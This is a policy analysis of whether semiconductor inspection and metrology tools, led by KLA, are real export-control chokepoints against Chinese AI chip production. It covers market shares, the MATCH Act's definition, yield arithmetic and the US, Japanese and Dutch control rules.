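Advantest in Japan and Teradyne in the United States dominate the market for testers, and Advantest is stronger in AI chips. Other firms, including FormFactor in the United States and Technoprobe in Italy, supply the probe cards. Market researchers usually count testers separately from process control, so KLA's share of process control does not cover them. A factory inspects a sample of its wafers, but it tests practically every AI chip that it intends to sell.

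### How much of the market KLA has

KLA (2026) reported revenue of $4.14 billion for the three months to September 2026. EconoTimes' *KLA Revenue Climbs 28.9% as Company Forecasts $4.7 Billion Quarter* (2026) attributes $3.75 billion of that, or 91%, to process control, including services. KLA expects total revenue of $4.5 to $4.9 billion in the following quarter.

Research firms sell market shares by tool class, but few of those figures are public. Most public estimates cover all of process control, and they differ on KLA's share. Castellano (2026), in *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs*, gives KLA 73.8% of a $12.9 billion metrology and inspection market in 2025, up from 72.6% the year before. Applied Materials is second with 9.8%, down from 11.1%. AllMind's *KLA Q3 FY2026 slides* reports 58% from KLA's own presentation, and the Henry Fund (2026), an investment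 fund at the University of Iowa, starts its forecast from 60%.

Castellano's number leaves about $2.1 billion for every company except KLA and Applied, which is hard to reconcile with what the others sell. Onto's revenue alone was about $1 billion in 2025, though some of that came from other products. Lasertec's yearly orders have recently been very roughly $0.7 to $1.5 billion. Those two companies would account for most or all of the $2.1 billion, leaving little or nothing for Hitachi High-Tech, ASML, Nova and Camtek. Castellano probably uses a narrower definition of the market, so around 60% seems a better guide to KLA's share of all inspection and metrology.

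Quartr and Henry Fund both give the widely quoted figure of 7.4% for process control's share of wafer equipment spending in 2025, but this is probably KLA's share alone. KLA puts that spending at about $120 billion, so 7.4% would be $8.9 billion. KLA's own sales of process control equipment, without services, were already more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025, which would leave little for other suppliers. If KLA has 58% of process control, the whole category takes nearly 13% of wafer equipment spending.

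The 58% and 74% figures are a poor guide to what a factory could do without KLA, because each is an average across tool classes that include optical inspection, where KLA is very hard to replace, and line-width measurement, where it hardly competes.

### One company's monopoly and several countries' monopoly

*Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) credits five companies with "a 100% market share in all metrology and inspection tools": Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave this testimony on export controls for chipmaking equipment to a House subcommittee in November 2025.

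This claim is wrong as worded, because KLA names Hitachi High-Tech, Onto and Lasertec among its competitors, and none of them is on McGuire's list. He cites a congressional report for the five companies' 80–85% share of the whole equipment market, but gives no source for the 100% figure.

The claim is much closer to the truth if it means that companies from the United States and friendly countries together make all the *advanced* metrology and inspection tools. Every leading supplier named above is American, Japanese, Dutch, Israeli or Italian, and Germany's Zeiss belongs on the list for masks. But 100% is still too strong without evidence. Chinese companies also sell such tools, and even an advanced chip has many layers with relatively large features, where a less sensitive tool may be good enough.

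If only one company makes a tool, its government can withhold the tool alone. If companies in three countries sell adequate versions, all three governments have to agree, and any one of them can undo the restriction by letting its companies keep selling. McGuire describes this happening with chipmaking equipment in general, with allied companies filling the gap left by US restrictions at several advanced Chinese factories and taking sales from American companies.

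The table shows the main suppliers in each class and the countries that would have to act together to withhold the tools. It leaves out Chinese suppliers.

| Tool class | Leading supplier | Main rivals | Countries that would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical inspection of patterned wafers | KLA | Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech | US, Japan |
| Bare-wafer inspection | KLA | Hitachi High-Tech | US, Japan |
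| Electron-beam inspection and review | Applied Materials, by its own account | KLA, Hitachi High-Tech, ASML | US, Japan, Netherlands |
| Line width (CD-SEM) | Hitachi High-Tech | Applied Materials | Japan, US |
| Overlay | KLA | ASML | US, Netherlands |
| Films and shapes | KLA | Onto, Nova, Bruker, Rigaku | US, Israel, Japan |
| Packaging inspection | KLA | Camtek, Onto | US, Israel |
| Electrical test | Advantest | Teradyne | Japan, US |

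The United States appears in every row, always alongside at least one other country. It comes closest to a national monopoly in optical inspection of patterned wafers, because KLA and Applied are both American and Hitachi High-Tech covers less of the work. The position is partly reversed for masks, because the tools that use EUV light come from Lasertec, which is Japanese, and Zeiss, which is German.

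Israel is missing from McGuire's list, but it matters because Nova and Camtek are based there and KLA and Applied both develop process control tools there. KLA also builds tools in Singapore, Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy and China, and CNA's *US semicon equipment maker KLA expands Singapore presence, 400 new jobs expected* (2026) reports that Singapore has become KLA's largest manufacturing site. So even a tool that only KLA sells may be subject to another country's export laws as well as American ones.

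### Why other toolmakers depend on KLA

In October 2015 Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition machines, agreed to buy KLA, then called KLA-Tencor, for about $10.6 billion. The two companies' products barely overlapped, but the US Justice Department told them it had serious concerns about the merger, and they abandoned it in October 2016.

The department feared that the merged company could use KLA's lead in inspection and metrology to hold back Lam's rivals. Companies such as Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron develop an etching machine by running test wafers through a prototype, measuring the results, adjusting the machine and trying again. They need measurements that their customers will trust, which often means using the same KLA tools as those customers. If KLA had supplied its newest tools to Lam first, or given Lam's rivals less help with them, Lam's machines could have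 been ready for the next generation of chips before theirs. Chipmakers choose equipment early in the development of each generation, so a toolmaker that is a few months late can lose years of sales.

This is good evidence that KLA's importance extends beyond chip factories, because the Justice Department had little other reason to oppose the deal. But it was a prediction about a merger that never took place, and it concerned delays in developing the most advanced tools. It doesn't show that a toolmaker needs KLA's newest products to develop a working machine. A company trying to reproduce a ten-year-old etching machine could learn a lot from inspection tools of the same age.

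According to McGuire, the United States has put the vast majority of Chinese chip-equipment companies on its Entity List, which bars exports of US-controlled goods to them unless the government grants a licence. McGuire discusses the effect on the components these companies buy, but the rule also covers KLA's inspection tools. This makes it harder for them to develop their own inspection tools and the etching and deposition machines that China needs to replace foreign ones.

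## How to test whether a tool is a real chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input that the target needs and cannot soon replace, and that the controlling states can withhold. Even if KLA had 90% of the market for some tool, a Chinese factory might not need to buy one, because it already owns enough or makes chips that don't require it. The examples here use China as the target because US chip controls mostly aim at it.

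Five questions, in this order, cover most of what matters:

1. Does the target need the tool for the chips it makes now or will make soon?
2. How much output or quality would it lose without the tool?
3. Could it use a rival's tool, an older model or a slower method instead?
4. How many of the tools does it already own?
5. Can the states that control the tool withhold it together?

Asking first whether the target needs the tool saves work, because even a rare tool gives no leverage over a target that doesn't need it. The answer depends on which chips the target's own factories make, and these may be several generations behind TSMC's.

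The loss is the hardest part to estimate. A factory's output of good chips is the number of wafers it finishes, times the chips on each wafer, times the yield. Losing an inspection tool mostly reduces the yield. Losing a metrology tool may leave the factory with nearly as many working chips, but more of them will be slow or use too much power.

A substitute doesn't have to be as good as the original. For example, US controls cover the newest machines for bonding stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Chinese companies can run older machines more slowly without adding much to the cost, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

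The count of tools should include those in every factory the target could draw on. The US restricts what SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can buy. But three other Chinese factories legally bought the kind of inspection and metrology equipment SMIC needed, according to industry sources in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). One belonged to Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips. The owners of the other two, SiEn and Pensun, told American suppliers they would use the equipment only for chips less advanced than 14 nm, according to a passage quoted in Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

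A factory that can't buy more inspection tools can maintain its output more easily than it can expand. Suppose a factory starts 25,000 wafers a month, which is 1,000 lots, and inspects one wafer from each lot at 30 steps. At an hour per inspection, it needs about 41 tools running day and night. If it doubles its output without adding tools, it has to skip every second lot or inspect at only 15 steps. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nm and below to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. With no extra tools, SMIC would have 44% less inspection time for each wafer.

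Getting suppliers to withhold a tool together is hard even when most of them are American. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, found in 2022 that the share of KLA's floor space outside the United States rose from zero in 2005 to 67% in 2020. Ordinary US export controls typically don't stop an American company from shipping to China from a foreign plant. The three biggest US toolmakers had told investors that they could, if necessary, supply blacklisted Chinese chipmakers from their foreign plants. The US government can extend its rules to foreign-made goods, but CSET warned that this gives companies a reason to design American technology out of their products.

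A US tool is also a weaker chokepoint if allied companies can help China replace it. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023) estimated that China would probably need decades to replace American equipment alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The estimate covered chipmaking equipment in general, with no breakdown by tool. CSIS thought that a deal with both countries had closed this gap. But two years later, Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new US controls six months late or not at all, and that Chinese companies used the delay to order years' worth of equipment.

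### The MATCH Act's definition

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and press allies to do the same, contains a test of its own. The June 2026 text, from Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, defines "key chokepoint" equipment by two conditions:

- The equipment or component must be an "applicable item", meaning that US export rules cover it or could cover it. The term includes foreign-made products with any controlled American content, and products containing chips that someone designed or made with American technology.
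- Officials led by the Commerce and State departments must determine that no "country of concern" produces it "in high volume and with capabilities comparable to" the US and allied product. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and any others that the secretary of state designates from an existing US list.

The definition also includes a minimum list of tools that qualify whatever the officials conclude. The list covers everything in categories 3B001 and 3B002 of the US control list, plus some lithography equipment from a third category. Category 3B002 is for test and inspection equipment, so some process control tools would qualify automatically.

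An April version, Baumgartner's (2026) *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, compared Chinese equipment with the product of "the global market leader". It also had a longer minimum list, which included all equipment and parts that already needed a US or allied licence under a policy of presumed refusal. The change of benchmark could matter for inspection tools. If a Chinese company sold large numbers of a wafer inspection tool as good as Hitachi High-Tech's but worse than KLA's, the April text would have kept the tool on the list, whereas officials could perhaps drop it under the June text.

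Both versions of the definition cover whether China can make an equivalent tool and whether US law can reach foreign equivalents. They leave out whether Chinese factories need the tool, what they would lose without it, how many they already own, and whether an inferior tool would be good enough. So a tool can meet the definition without giving anyone leverage over chip production.

There are still reasonable arguments for a simple definition. Officials can find out what Chinese toolmakers sell, but SMIC's yields and tool counts are secret. A bill that required proof of lost output might never control anything. And if China doesn't need a tool yet, controlling it keeps China from stockpiling it, and suppliers lose few sales. But the bill will cover more tools than those whose loss would reduce China's output of AI chips, so its list doesn't show which tools are real chokepoints.

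### An illustration of what lost yield costs

The figures in this example are illustrative, not data from a real factory. The example assumes an AI chip with an area of 8 cm², 64 of which fit on a wafer. The Poisson formula, exp(−A × D), gives the yields in the second column of the table. The last column gives the yield of a 1 cm² chip, about the size of a phone processor.

| Defect density (per cm²) | Yield of the 8 cm² chip | Good chips out of 64 | Yield of a 1 cm² chip |
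|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 29 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 13 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 6 | 74% |

Each additional 0.1 defects per square centimeter reduces the remaining output of working AI chips by 55% and of phone-sized chips by about 10%. A factory with worsening process control would therefore have good reason to switch to phone chips.

An extra 0.1 fatal defects per cm² is not many. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 cm², so this adds roughly 70 fatal defects per wafer. In a process with more than 700 steps, one extra fatal defect per wafer for every ten steps would be enough to cause that increase.

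The evidence on how much worse a factory would do without its inspection tools is indirect. Price and Sutherland give the example of a fault that spoils a quarter of the output for a month before anyone notices. One such fault a year would reduce annual output by about 2%. To lose 55%, a factory would need nearly three such faults at all times. That seems unlikely in a mature process but quite possible in a new one, where many things are wrong at once.

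Comparing SMIC with TSMC doesn't show whether inspection tools are a chokepoint either. Cerebras used a defect density of about 0.1 per square centimeter for TSMC's 5 nm process, and published estimates of SMIC's yield imply 0.14 to 0.24. Fortune (2025) reports that CSIS attributed SMIC's low yields to a lack of equipment, but SMIC lacked etching and deposition machines as well as inspection tools, and it has no EUV scanners. It also still owns foreign inspection tools, so its current yield doesn't show what would happen without them.

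Slower learning is probably a bigger danger to the factory than a sudden fall in steady output. Most of the work of introducing a process is finding a cause of defects, changing something, and inspecting again to see if it helped. Suppose two factories start a new process at a defect density of 0.5, and both could eventually reach 0.1. The first has good inspection tools and halves the excess above 0.1 every six months, while the second has poor tools and takes twelve months to halve it.

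After one year, the first factory gets 13 good AI chips per wafer and the second gets 6. After two years, the figures are 24 and 13. Over those two years, the second factory makes about half as many good chips as the first. After five years, the difference is small, at 29 and 26 chips per wafer.

These numbers are also invented, but the pattern should hold for a wide range of assumptions. Withholding inspection tools would hurt China most if it kept moving to new processes, and less and less if it stayed with one it already had. Factories also inspect fewer lots as a process matures, so an old process can run on fewer tools.

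### EUV mask inspection depends on EUV scanners

Actinic mask inspection looks like the best chokepoint if one considers only the suppliers. Lasertec appears to have no direct rival, the substitutes are worse, Japan could withhold the tools on its own, and China presumably owns few or none.

SMIC prints with DUV light only, so it has no EUV masks to inspect. If Lasertec never sold another of its EUV mask inspection tools, ABICS and ACTIS, to anyone in China, SMIC would make as many AI chips as before. The tools would matter only if China obtained EUV scanners, and Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to develop its own before 2030.

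How much the mask tools matter would then depend on how China got the scanners. If it somehow bought or smuggled a few, it would lack the surrounding technology, and not having mask inspection tools could delay it for a long time. If it built its own, it would already have solved many of the problems of building an ACTIS, so the scanner and mask inspection barriers are less independent than they look.

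Even then the loss would be partial, since chipmakers were selling EUV chips before ACTIS existed. Blank inspection is harder to skip, but a Chinese mask shop that could buy inspected blanks from AGC or Hoya would not need its own ABICS, so Japan would have to withhold the blanks too.

Withholding these tools from China has no effect on chip output today, but that is not a reason to sell them. Not selling them costs Lasertec very little, and a Chinese mask shop with a few years' head start on EUV masks would be a problem if China ever got EUV scanners. The MATCH Act's definition would still cover the tools as long as no country of concern makes a comparable tool in high volume.

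### Wafer inspection matters to DUV factories now

The need for optical wafer inspection is much stronger, because a factory without EUV has more to inspect. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open a Huawei phone chip made with N+3, SMIC's newest process. The finest wires were 32.5 nm apart, measured centre to centre. A single DUV exposure can print lines no closer than about 80 nm apart.

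SMIC appears to get around this limit with self-aligned quadruple patterning. For lines 32.5 nm apart, the scanner first prints lines four times as far apart, at 130 nm. A deposition machine coats them with a thin film, and an etching machine removes the film everywhere except on the sides of each line. Removing the original lines leaves two thin walls in place of each one. Repeating the procedure on those walls doubles the number again. Further exposures cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap, and each cut must land on the right line.

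Each of these steps can add particles or leave a wall too thick, and engineers have to find these defects before they can correct them. TSMC's similarly dense N6 process has the equivalent wires about 40 nm apart, which takes only double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that SMIC matches N6's density but needs a more complex process and more process control to do it. They also expect SMIC's next process to need quadruple patterning on at least one more layer.

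SMIC has several ways to limit the damage if it can't buy more KLA tools. Most of the features it prints are about the same size as those TSMC printed at 7 nm in 2018, so inspection tools from that time can probably find a good share of its defects. Engineers can also scan with smaller pixels, which is slower, or use electron beams to inspect the places where they expect defects. Chinese factories have also been buying foreign inspection tools for years, and CSIS has described some of these purchases.

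The United States would also need Japan to join in, because Hitachi High-Tech has an adequate tool for some of the work.

Judged by all five questions, optical wafer inspection seems to be a real but partial chokepoint. Cutting off new tools would do little to the chips SMIC already makes, but it would probably slow SMIC's move to its next process and the spread of its current one to other companies. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong at the government's direction. This weakens controls that name only SMIC, but Hua Hong has to learn a difficult process and needs enough inspection tools to do it.

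### Line-width measurement is easier to stretch

Quadruple patterning makes line-width measurement more important too. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3's finest wires alternate between widths of 21.5 and 24 nm, because the lines form at different steps. To trace an error to the step that caused it, the factory has to measure each group of lines separately. If it doesn't, many chips will still work, but they will run slower or use more power than they should.

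A DUV factory needs CD-SEMs, but it can cope with a shortage of them more easily than with a shortage of inspection tools, because a CD-SEM measures a few sites instead of searching the whole wafer. An older electron microscope can still resolve a 20 nm line, though less precisely. The factory can also measure repeated structures with optical tools.

Line-width measurement is the weakest chokepoint of the three. The United States acting alone could withhold only Applied Materials' CD-SEMs, and Japan only Hitachi High-Tech's. Even if both withheld them, China would probably lose some chip speed and engineering time before it lost much output.

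### Could China just accept poor yield?

Lower yield makes chips more expensive, but it may not stop a government that wants AI chips for national security, because the government can pay for extra wafers and throw most of the chips away. In the illustration above, a fall in yield from 45% to 9% means that each good chip takes five times as many wafers. That would ruin a commercial chipmaker, but a large state might well decide to pay for it.

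Published estimates of SMIC's yield give this objection some support. According to the version of CSIS's passage on the forum SemiWiki, the logic die in Huawei's Ascend 910B has an area of about 666 mm², and about 80 fit on a wafer, of which some 16 work fully. CSIS published this 20% estimate in March 2025. A few weeks earlier, the Financial Times had reported a yield of almost 40% for the 910C, which combines two such dies, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports a forecast of 30% for the end of 2025.

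The last column of the table gives the defect density that would produce each yield under the Poisson formula, assuming all three figures are for a single die.

| Estimate | Yield | Implied defect density (per cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | 20% | 0.24 |
| Financial Times, February 2025 | about 40% | 0.14 |
| Morgan Stanley, forecast for end of 2025 | 30% | 0.18 |

CSIS and the Financial Times both relied on unnamed sources, and they may be counting different things. CSIS counted only fully working dies and said an unknown additional share worked but performed worse. A separate estimate for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, is close to the CSIS figure. Tom's Hardware reports that about one in five of the chips SMIC makes for Cambricon meets the target.

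Huawei kept making AI chips at these yields. According to Tsai and Li, its Ascend production first became profitable at a 40% yield, so Huawei had been willing to run it at a loss. But Huawei's willingness to accept poor yields explains only part of its output. Patel and colleagues found that TSMC had made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei, in violation of export controls, and that production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without them. They also found that SMIC devoted a relatively small share of its capacity to Ascend because phone processors made better business sense.

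Huawei has also reduced how much silicon it loses at a given defect density. Epoch AI reports that its Ascend 950, the main chip for 2026, has two logic dies of about 400 mm² in place of the 910C's two larger ones, probably to improve yield. At a defect density of 0.24, a die of that size yields 38%, and about 140 fit on a wafer. The wafer then provides twice as much working silicon as with the larger dies, about the same gain as raising the larger die's yield from 20% to 40%. The change required no inspection tools, though it leaves each chip with less silicon to compute with. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* likewise argues that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese AI chips reasonable yields.

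Whether the objection succeeds depends on wafers more than on money, because a state can't quickly buy extra advanced capacity when the scanners are under export control too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, of which 1.07 million are Ascend 950s and 430,000 are 910Cs. If SMIC made all the logic dies at a defect density of 0.24, it would need about 8,000 wafers a month. If worse inspection raised the density to 0.34, it would need about 14,000. (This ignores packaging losses and any TSMC dies that Huawei has left.)

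Estimates of how many advanced wafers China can make differ widely. Patel and colleagues forecast 60,000 a month for SMIC in 2026. TrendForce, citing Nikkei in February 2026, put Chinese output of 7 nm and 5 nm class wafers at fewer than 20,000, with a goal of 100,000. If Patel and colleagues are right, the extra 6,000 wafers are a tenth of SMIC's capacity, and China could accept the loss. If Nikkei is right, Huawei's share of China's advanced wafers would rise from at least 40% to at least 70%, and other designers would lose most of theirs.

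The lower figure fits better with *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, in which Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. Fifteen companies would not be competing for those wafers if SMIC had plenty to spare. SMIC may have the capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast, with demand growing faster, but losing wafers would still leave some companies with fewer chips.

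When chips are waiting for memory, a few more ruined logic dies don't reduce the number of finished chips. Patel and colleagues expected HBM, not logic, to limit Huawei's production in 2026, and Epoch AI still considers HBM the main bottleneck. But Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 output is a version of the 950 that uses a slower kind of memory, which China can make in quantity. Logic wafers are more likely to be the limit for those chips. Chinese HBM production is also growing fast. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Huawei would therefore probably lose more chips to poor yield in 2028 than it does now, unless SMIC's capacity has grown even faster than Huawei's memory supply.

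## Restricting sales of inspection and metrology tools

A country-wide control requires a licence to export a tool to any buyer in a country, and officials normally refuse it. An entity-based control covers only named companies, or factories that do a particular kind of work. Neither fits inspection and metrology tools very well, because the same machine is useful for old processes and new ones. A wafer inspection tool sensitive enough for SMIC's 7 nm lines can also help a factory that makes 28 nm chips for cars. A country-wide control would end a lot of trade unrelated to AI. An entity-based control allows that trade to continue, but the exporter has to know who the buyer really is and where the tool will be in two years.

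Governments can control components as well as whole tools. Refusing to sell finished tools hurts chip factories, while refusing to sell lasers, image sensors and precision stages hurts Chinese companies that are trying to build their own tools. Component controls can also constrain allied companies. If a Japanese inspection tool contains an American laser, the United States can allow the laser's sale on condition that the finished tool doesn't go to China.

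The United States also claims authority over foreign tools directly, through its foreign direct product rule. A tool made in Japan or Israel falls under US export law if American technology, software or equipment played a specified part in making it. Since December 2024, the rule has also covered tools sold to some buyers if they contain even one chip made with American equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes these rules, tells exporters to presume that any chip was made this way. Every modern inspection tool contains chips, so in principle the United States could control them all. It refrains mostly because of how its allies would react.

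### What the US rules cover

The October 2022 rules added no inspection or metrology tools to the US control list. Their new category for chipmaking equipment, 3B090, covered machines that deposit films and metal. The rules affected KLA by requiring a licence to send almost any kind of US-controlled goods to a Chinese factory that made advanced-node chips. They also restricted the support American citizens and companies could give such factories.

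The October 2023 rules (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) abolished 3B090 and moved its contents into two older categories, 3B001 for manufacturing equipment and 3B002 for test and inspection equipment. They also added the first inspection tools, as 3B002.c: "Inspection equipment designed for 'EUV' mask blanks or 'EUV' patterned masks." This control applies country-wide to China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. The rest of 3B002 covers equipment for testing microwave devices, which have little to do with AI chips.

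The tools that matter to a DUV factory came in with the third set of rules, in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two categories that include them, 3B993 and 3B994. The thresholds are as follows:

- **3B993.q.1** covers inspection of patterned wafers of 300 mm or more, if the tool can detect defects of 21 nm or smaller. It must also have a light source below 400 nm, an electron beam with a resolution of 1.65 nm or better, a cold field emission source (a particularly sharp type of electron source), or at least two electron-beam sources.
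- **3B993.q.2.a** covers stand-alone tools that measure the shape of a wafer before exposure and use the result to improve the overlay or focus of an EUV scanner or an advanced DUV one.
- **3B993.q.2.b** covers tools that measure focus or overlay on product wafers with an accuracy of 0.5 nm or better. The tool must also either fit into the machine that coats and develops the wafer, or switch wavelength and take a measurement in less than 25 milliseconds.
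- **3B994.q.3** covers optical tools that measure films or shapes on 300 mm wafers, if they contain software for measuring non-planar transistors, the upright kind that advanced logic chips use.

The 21 nm threshold is fairly strict. Intel's engineers were looking for defects of about 10 nm, so the control also covers tools that are much less sensitive than the best. The overlay threshold is easier to avoid. A highly accurate tool that takes 30 milliseconds to change wavelength and is separate from the coating machine falls outside 3B993. A factory that bought it would get equally good measurements, but fewer per wafer. The 3B994 threshold depends on software, so in principle a supplier could sell the same optics without the models and leave the buyer to write its own.

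Everything else falls into two older categories, 3B991 and 3B992, whose thresholds date from a much earlier generation of chips. Ordinary Chinese factories can buy these tools without a licence, because the controls are for anti-terrorism reasons and apply to countries such as Iran and North Korea. 3B992 includes wafer inspection tools that find defects of 0.6 micrometres or less, line-width tools with a resolution of 1 micrometre or finer, and most chip testers. It also includes CD-SEMs and, presumably, most packaging inspection tools. 3B991 includes DUV mask inspection tools. Tools for inspecting bare wafers also fall outside 3B993, which covers only patterned wafers.

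The Bureau of Industry and Security didn't make the 3B993 controls country-wide because the machines they cover help to make advanced-node chips but also have legitimate uses in older production. In its view, these machines "do not warrant nationwide license requirements or a presumption of denial". It kept country-wide controls for equipment that factories use only for advanced chips. The result is a little perverse, because the strictest control applies to EUV mask inspection tools, which SMIC can't use yet, and the looser one to the sensitive wafer inspection tools that it needs now.

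The looser control works through the Entity List. The December 2024 rules added a Footnote 5 designation to certain Chinese companies on the list that make advanced-node chips or could help make them. The foreign direct product rule applies to many foreign tools sold to these companies. However, companies in 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, are mostly exempt when they ship from their home country, because their governments have the authority to impose their own controls on the tools. Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore are not among the 33.

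The table shows whether a foreign-made tool needs a US licence to go to a Footnote 5 factory in China, assuming the tool contains a chip made with American equipment.

| Tool | Japanese company, shipping from Japan | Japanese company, shipping from Singapore | Israeli company, shipping from Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV mask inspection (3B002.c) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive wafer inspection, overlay, wafer shape (3B993) | No | Yes | Yes |
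| Optical film and shape measurement for non-planar transistors (3B994) | No | No | Yes |
| Line width, other wafer inspection, testers (3B992) | No | No | Yes |
| DUV mask inspection (3B991) | No | No | Yes |

The last column is important for Nova and Camtek, the two Israeli suppliers. A Footnote 5 factory that loses KLA's film measurement tools can't simply buy Nova's. The rules also seem to close the route CSET described in 2022, in which an American company ships to a blacklisted chipmaker from a foreign plant, since an American company in Singapore gets the same treatment as the Israeli one in the table. But a tool from Hitachi High-Tech in Japan needs no US licence, so access to the obvious substitute for some of KLA's tools depends on Japanese law.

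Officials also review Footnote 5 applications case by case, without presuming refusal, when an uncontrolled foreign tool does the same job as a controlled one. This protects American companies from losing sales when buyers could get an equivalent tool elsewhere, but it means that a gap in Japan's rules can loosen the American ones.

### Japan and the Netherlands

Japan's rules took effect on 23 July 2023 and added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list. Eleven were for depositing films, one was for inspection, and the rest were for cleaning, etching, heating and lithography. The inspection entry covers the same equipment as 3B002.c, which is used to inspect EUV mask blanks and patterned EUV masks. The rules require a licence for every destination, with a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries, and don't name China.

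The Japanese rules cover Lasertec's ABICS and ACTIS but leave out Hitachi High-Tech's wafer inspection tools and its CD-SEMs, the scanning electron microscopes that factories use to check line width. In 2024 Japan added some scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips, and the United States created a matching category, 3B903. Both controls target microscopes that stitch many images together into a picture of a whole chip, which is useful for copying a design. They probably don't cover CD-SEMs.

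The Dutch rules of September 2023 covered scanners, some deposition machines and equipment for EUV pellicles, but no inspection tools. The government extended the rules to more DUV scanners a year later. From April 2025 it also required licences for certain measuring and inspection equipment, which brought the Netherlands closer to the US rules of December 2024. ASML said it expected no further effect on its business, so either these tools were a small part of its sales to China or it had already allowed for the change.

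Germany and Israel also supply important tools, but neither has joined the Japanese and Dutch arrangements in the same public way. This hardly matters yet for Zeiss's EUV mask review tool, for the same reason as with Lasertec's tools.

### What the controls have done to sales

The US House Select Committee on China reported in October 2025 that Chinese buyers spent $38 billion in 2024 with five toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. This was 39% of the five companies' revenue and about two-thirds more than Chinese buyers had spent in 2022, the year the controls began. Most of these sales were legal. The committee called for country-wide controls in place of bans on particular companies, and for controls on components as well.

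In October 2022, KLA told investors that the new rules would cost it $600 million to $900 million in revenue in 2023. It may well have lost those sales, but other sales more than replaced them. KLA's revenue from China rose from roughly $2.9 billion (about 27% of its total) in the year to June 2023 to roughly $4.2 billion (43%) in the year to June 2024. Chinese factories making older chips were expanding quickly, and all of them had reason to buy before the rules got tighter.

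The December 2024 rules were the first to name KLA's main products. KLA estimated that they would cost it about $500 million in 2025, plus or minus $100 million. The $500 million is about 4% of its revenue. China's share of KLA's revenue fell to about 33% in the year to June 2025, and KLA expected it to be below 30% in 2026.

The falling share makes the controls look more effective than they were. One-third of that year's revenue was still about $4 billion, only slightly less than the year before. The share fell mainly because TSMC and the memory makers were buying much more to make AI chips.

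These figures are better evidence of toolmakers' costs than of the effect on Chinese chip production. If the 2024 rules stopped exactly the $500 million of tools that SMIC and its partners needed for 7 nm, they were very effective, and the remaining $4 billion is irrelevant. If the $4 billion included tools that later moved to those lines, the rules achieved much less. KLA doesn't publish sales by customer in China, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth. But the costs do seem modest compared with the warnings, since KLA's total revenue grew strongly in the year after it lost the sales.

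### How restricted factories get tools anyway

The easiest way around an entity-based control is to buy through a company that isn't on the list. The Commerce Department has to evaluate each subsidiary or affiliate of a listed company separately, according to Tom's Hardware (*Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*), so a new company can buy tools until officials find it. SiEn and Pensun had already bought their inspection tools when the department added them to the Entity List in December 2024, in a batch of 140 entities by Friedman, O'Casey and Xing's (2024) count.

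Adding a company to the Entity List doesn't necessarily stop sales to it. When the United States listed SMIC in 2020, it presumed it would refuse export licenses only for goods "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Very few inspection tools are uniquely required at any node, because a tool bought for a 28 nm line will also find many of the defects on a 7 nm line.

A factory can also resell a tool or move it. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* describes lawmakers' concern that Chinese chipmakers buy equipment for older factories and later redeploy it. In 2023, a commenter on the US rules doubted that Washington could control a tool's use after it reached China. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that a resale inside China already needs a US licence, that toolmakers usually have staff at the factory, and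 that Chinese import certificates help trace diversion.

Under US rules, a transfer means a change of end user or end use, so a Chinese factory that sells its KLA tool to SMIC breaks the rules even if the tool never leaves the country. But enforcement depends on someone noticing the transfer. KLA's engineers would probably notice if a tool they serviced every month went missing, but they would have more trouble noticing that a tool still in the right building was inspecting wafers from somewhere else. Inspection tools are easier to misuse in this way than etching machines, because a wafer can be brought from another production line for inspection and then returned, while an etching machine is much more closely tied to one process.

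The last way around the controls is legal. Japan's export control list leaves out wafer inspection tools, and the US rule exempts Japanese companies that ship from Japan. So Hitachi High-Tech can sell wafer inspection tools to factories that KLA may not supply, unless Japanese officials intervene case by case.

### The MATCH Act

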